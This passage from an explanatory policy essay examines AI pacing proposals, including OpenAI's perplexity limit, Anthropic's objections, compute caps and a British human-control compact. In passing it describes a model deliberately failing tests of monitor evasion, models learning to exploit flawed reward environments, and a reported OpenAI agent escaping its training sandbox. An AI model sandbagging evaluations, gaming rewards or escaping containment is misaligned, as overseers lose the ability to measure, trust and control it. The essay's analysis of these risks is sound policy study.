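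The EU code reduces this incentive somewhat by requiring companies to set measurable tiers and give reasons for them. But a company that sets a strict tier still takes on more obligations than a company that sets a lenient one, unless the AI Office objects to the lenient tier. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes SB 53 as requiring greater transparency about thresholds. That transparency can embarrass a company whose thresholds are obviously weak, but it is less effective when a threshold is too vague to compare with other companies' thresholds.

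There is no direct evidence that any company has weakened its wording to reduce its legal risk. The most suggestive case is Anthropic, which dropped its promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But Williams and Freund report that the reasons were competition and pressure not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. They also mention that Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. Breaking the voluntary policy would therefore not automatically have broken the law, which makes legal risk a weaker explanation for the change.

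A company that keeps two documents can put ambitious goals in the voluntary one without making each of them a legal duty, which probably encourages ambition. But the attorney general can most easily enforce the other document, which contains fewer promises. California also bans materially misleading statements in either document about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that sincerely meant to keep a promise and later dropped it would probably have a good defense.

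Most companies already described their thresholds in words before SB 53 took effect, so the laws can't be the main reason their frameworks are vague. But the laws give companies little reason to add numbers. Lawmakers could change that by requiring every company to state a figure and by punishing concealed failures much more heavily than reported ones.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for the AI industry to slow down together, but nobody had settled how to measure its speed, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) points out. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a measure that all the leading companies could share. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen before.

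A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and gives a probability to every possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower log-perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would be a minimum that models must stay above.

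OpenAI measures this on its own internal source code, where GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities to appear between about 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He proposes that companies agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet "a certain concrete milestone". One example he gives of such a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

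In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on November 30, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, backed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it.

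Perplexity doesn't measure the chance of a catastrophe, or even the ability to cause one, so the limit is less like a risk threshold than it may appear. Somebody has to guess which value is dangerous. The milestone also needs its own test. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on LessWrong, argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, the limit could become a ban, as Stuart Russell's would.

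### Does the number track capability?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss figures on December 4 and welcomed the idea of shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that pretraining loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards. He compares OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The numbers below are as Faisal reports them.

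| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern: their losses were almost identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss is a fair guide to its minimum capability but not its maximum. This is a serious objection, because anyone who wants to keep capability below a limit needs to know the maximum.

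The weakness of a limit on pretraining loss would have been even more serious a few years ago. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in that time. Pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would restrict companies more now. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI took its measurements on a small amount of text, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artifact of the measurement.

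### How easy is it to game?

Kaplan also argues that a company could worsen a model's loss at almost no cost and without making the model less capable. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. Such a model can still be extremely capable, but it gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, one such token in the test text makes the perplexity infinite.

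An auditor would notice that immediately, but a company could be subtler. Suppose it trains a model to make the correct token 150 times less likely on just 1% of the test text. This adds

0.01 × ln 150 ≈ 0.05

to the log-perplexity, which is nearly twice the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. A model at 0.69, in the range that worries Pachocki, would appear to be at 0.74. If the company confined the damage to odd formatting that rarely matters in use, its customers might never notice.

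Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and briefly retrain the model to bring out abilities the company has hidden. A private set of test text would also help, because the company wouldn't know what to sabotage. They expect auditors to catch blatant cheating but struggle with ambiguous cases, such as a company switching to a different training objective for good technical reasons.

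Even honest companies can get different numbers for equally good models. Suppose two models assign the same overall probability to a passage, so that −ln p sums to 900 for each. A model that splits the passage into 1,000 tokens averages 0.90 per token, while one that splits it into 1,250 averages 0.72. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this problem, and OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment wasn't hard. Still, the difference in tokens gives Anthropic its own reason to dislike the simplest version of the limit.

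Manheim, who helped devise a well-known classification of Goodhart effects, thinks perplexity is harder to game than most plausible alternatives. That seems right for accidental distortion, since a company can't easily improve its model's perplexity by training it on a few kinds of question. His view is less reassuring under a limit, because companies would be trying to make their models look worse, and it is usually easier to fail a test deliberately than to pass it.

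### More reinforcement learning

Kaplan's remaining objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would work harder on reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. According to 凤凰网's Chinese report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. A model rewarded for exploiting a badly designed task may learn to exploit other tasks.

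The scores in the table support the first half of the argument, because they show that a company could make large gains this way without crossing the limit. The second half is less certain, because companies already have strong commercial reasons to do all the reinforcement learning that is profitable, and nobody has estimated how much more they would do under a limit. Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

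Under a limit, companies would also keep discovering better training methods, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarizing Anthropic's reply. Capabilities could then jump if somebody stole those methods or the companies lifted the limit. Larsen and colleagues still favor the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think even a temporary slowdown is worth having and that companies could later amend a flawed standard.

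Kaplan would track three things alongside loss: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants outside auditors to work inside the companies. The three measures are closer than loss to what people fear, but they are no easier to verify. A model might deliberately do badly on a test of whether it can evade monitors, and Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about whether Anthropic's research might have reached twice its normal pace.

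Other proposals limit companies' activities rather than their models' capabilities. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that a company use at most 15% of its computing power for research that makes models more capable, with an independent auditor verifying compliance. They estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but companies would have a reason to label capability research as safety research.

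Amodei announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. An auditor with access to the company's records could fairly easily check whether Anthropic had waited, but that wouldn't show whether two weeks is long enough to find anything wrong with a model.

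### Always in control

The British government has proposed an absolute aim without a number. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office said in "We need to draw a line in the sand" that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wants international principles to come before a dedicated British AI law, so British companies have no new duty for now.

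A rule that people must always keep control of AI doesn't require a perplexity score that companies could game, and few governments would object to the principle. But "always" is stricter than one in 100 million, and "control" could mean many things. In September 2026, according to Constantin, an OpenAI agent escaped from the restricted environment in which the company was training it, and OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models. One could say that people lost control when the agent escaped, or that they kept it because they could still stop the training. If the escape counts as losing control, companies have already broken the rule. Otherwise, the rule may allow quite serious failures, and a government could claim to have met its aim until a disaster happened.

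The American food law that banned carcinogens at any dose at least specified what regulators should look for. The Manchester Compact would need to do the same, for example by defining loss-of-control incidents to include brief escapes and near misses. Countries could then require companies to report every incident and let outside investigators decide which cases meet the definition.
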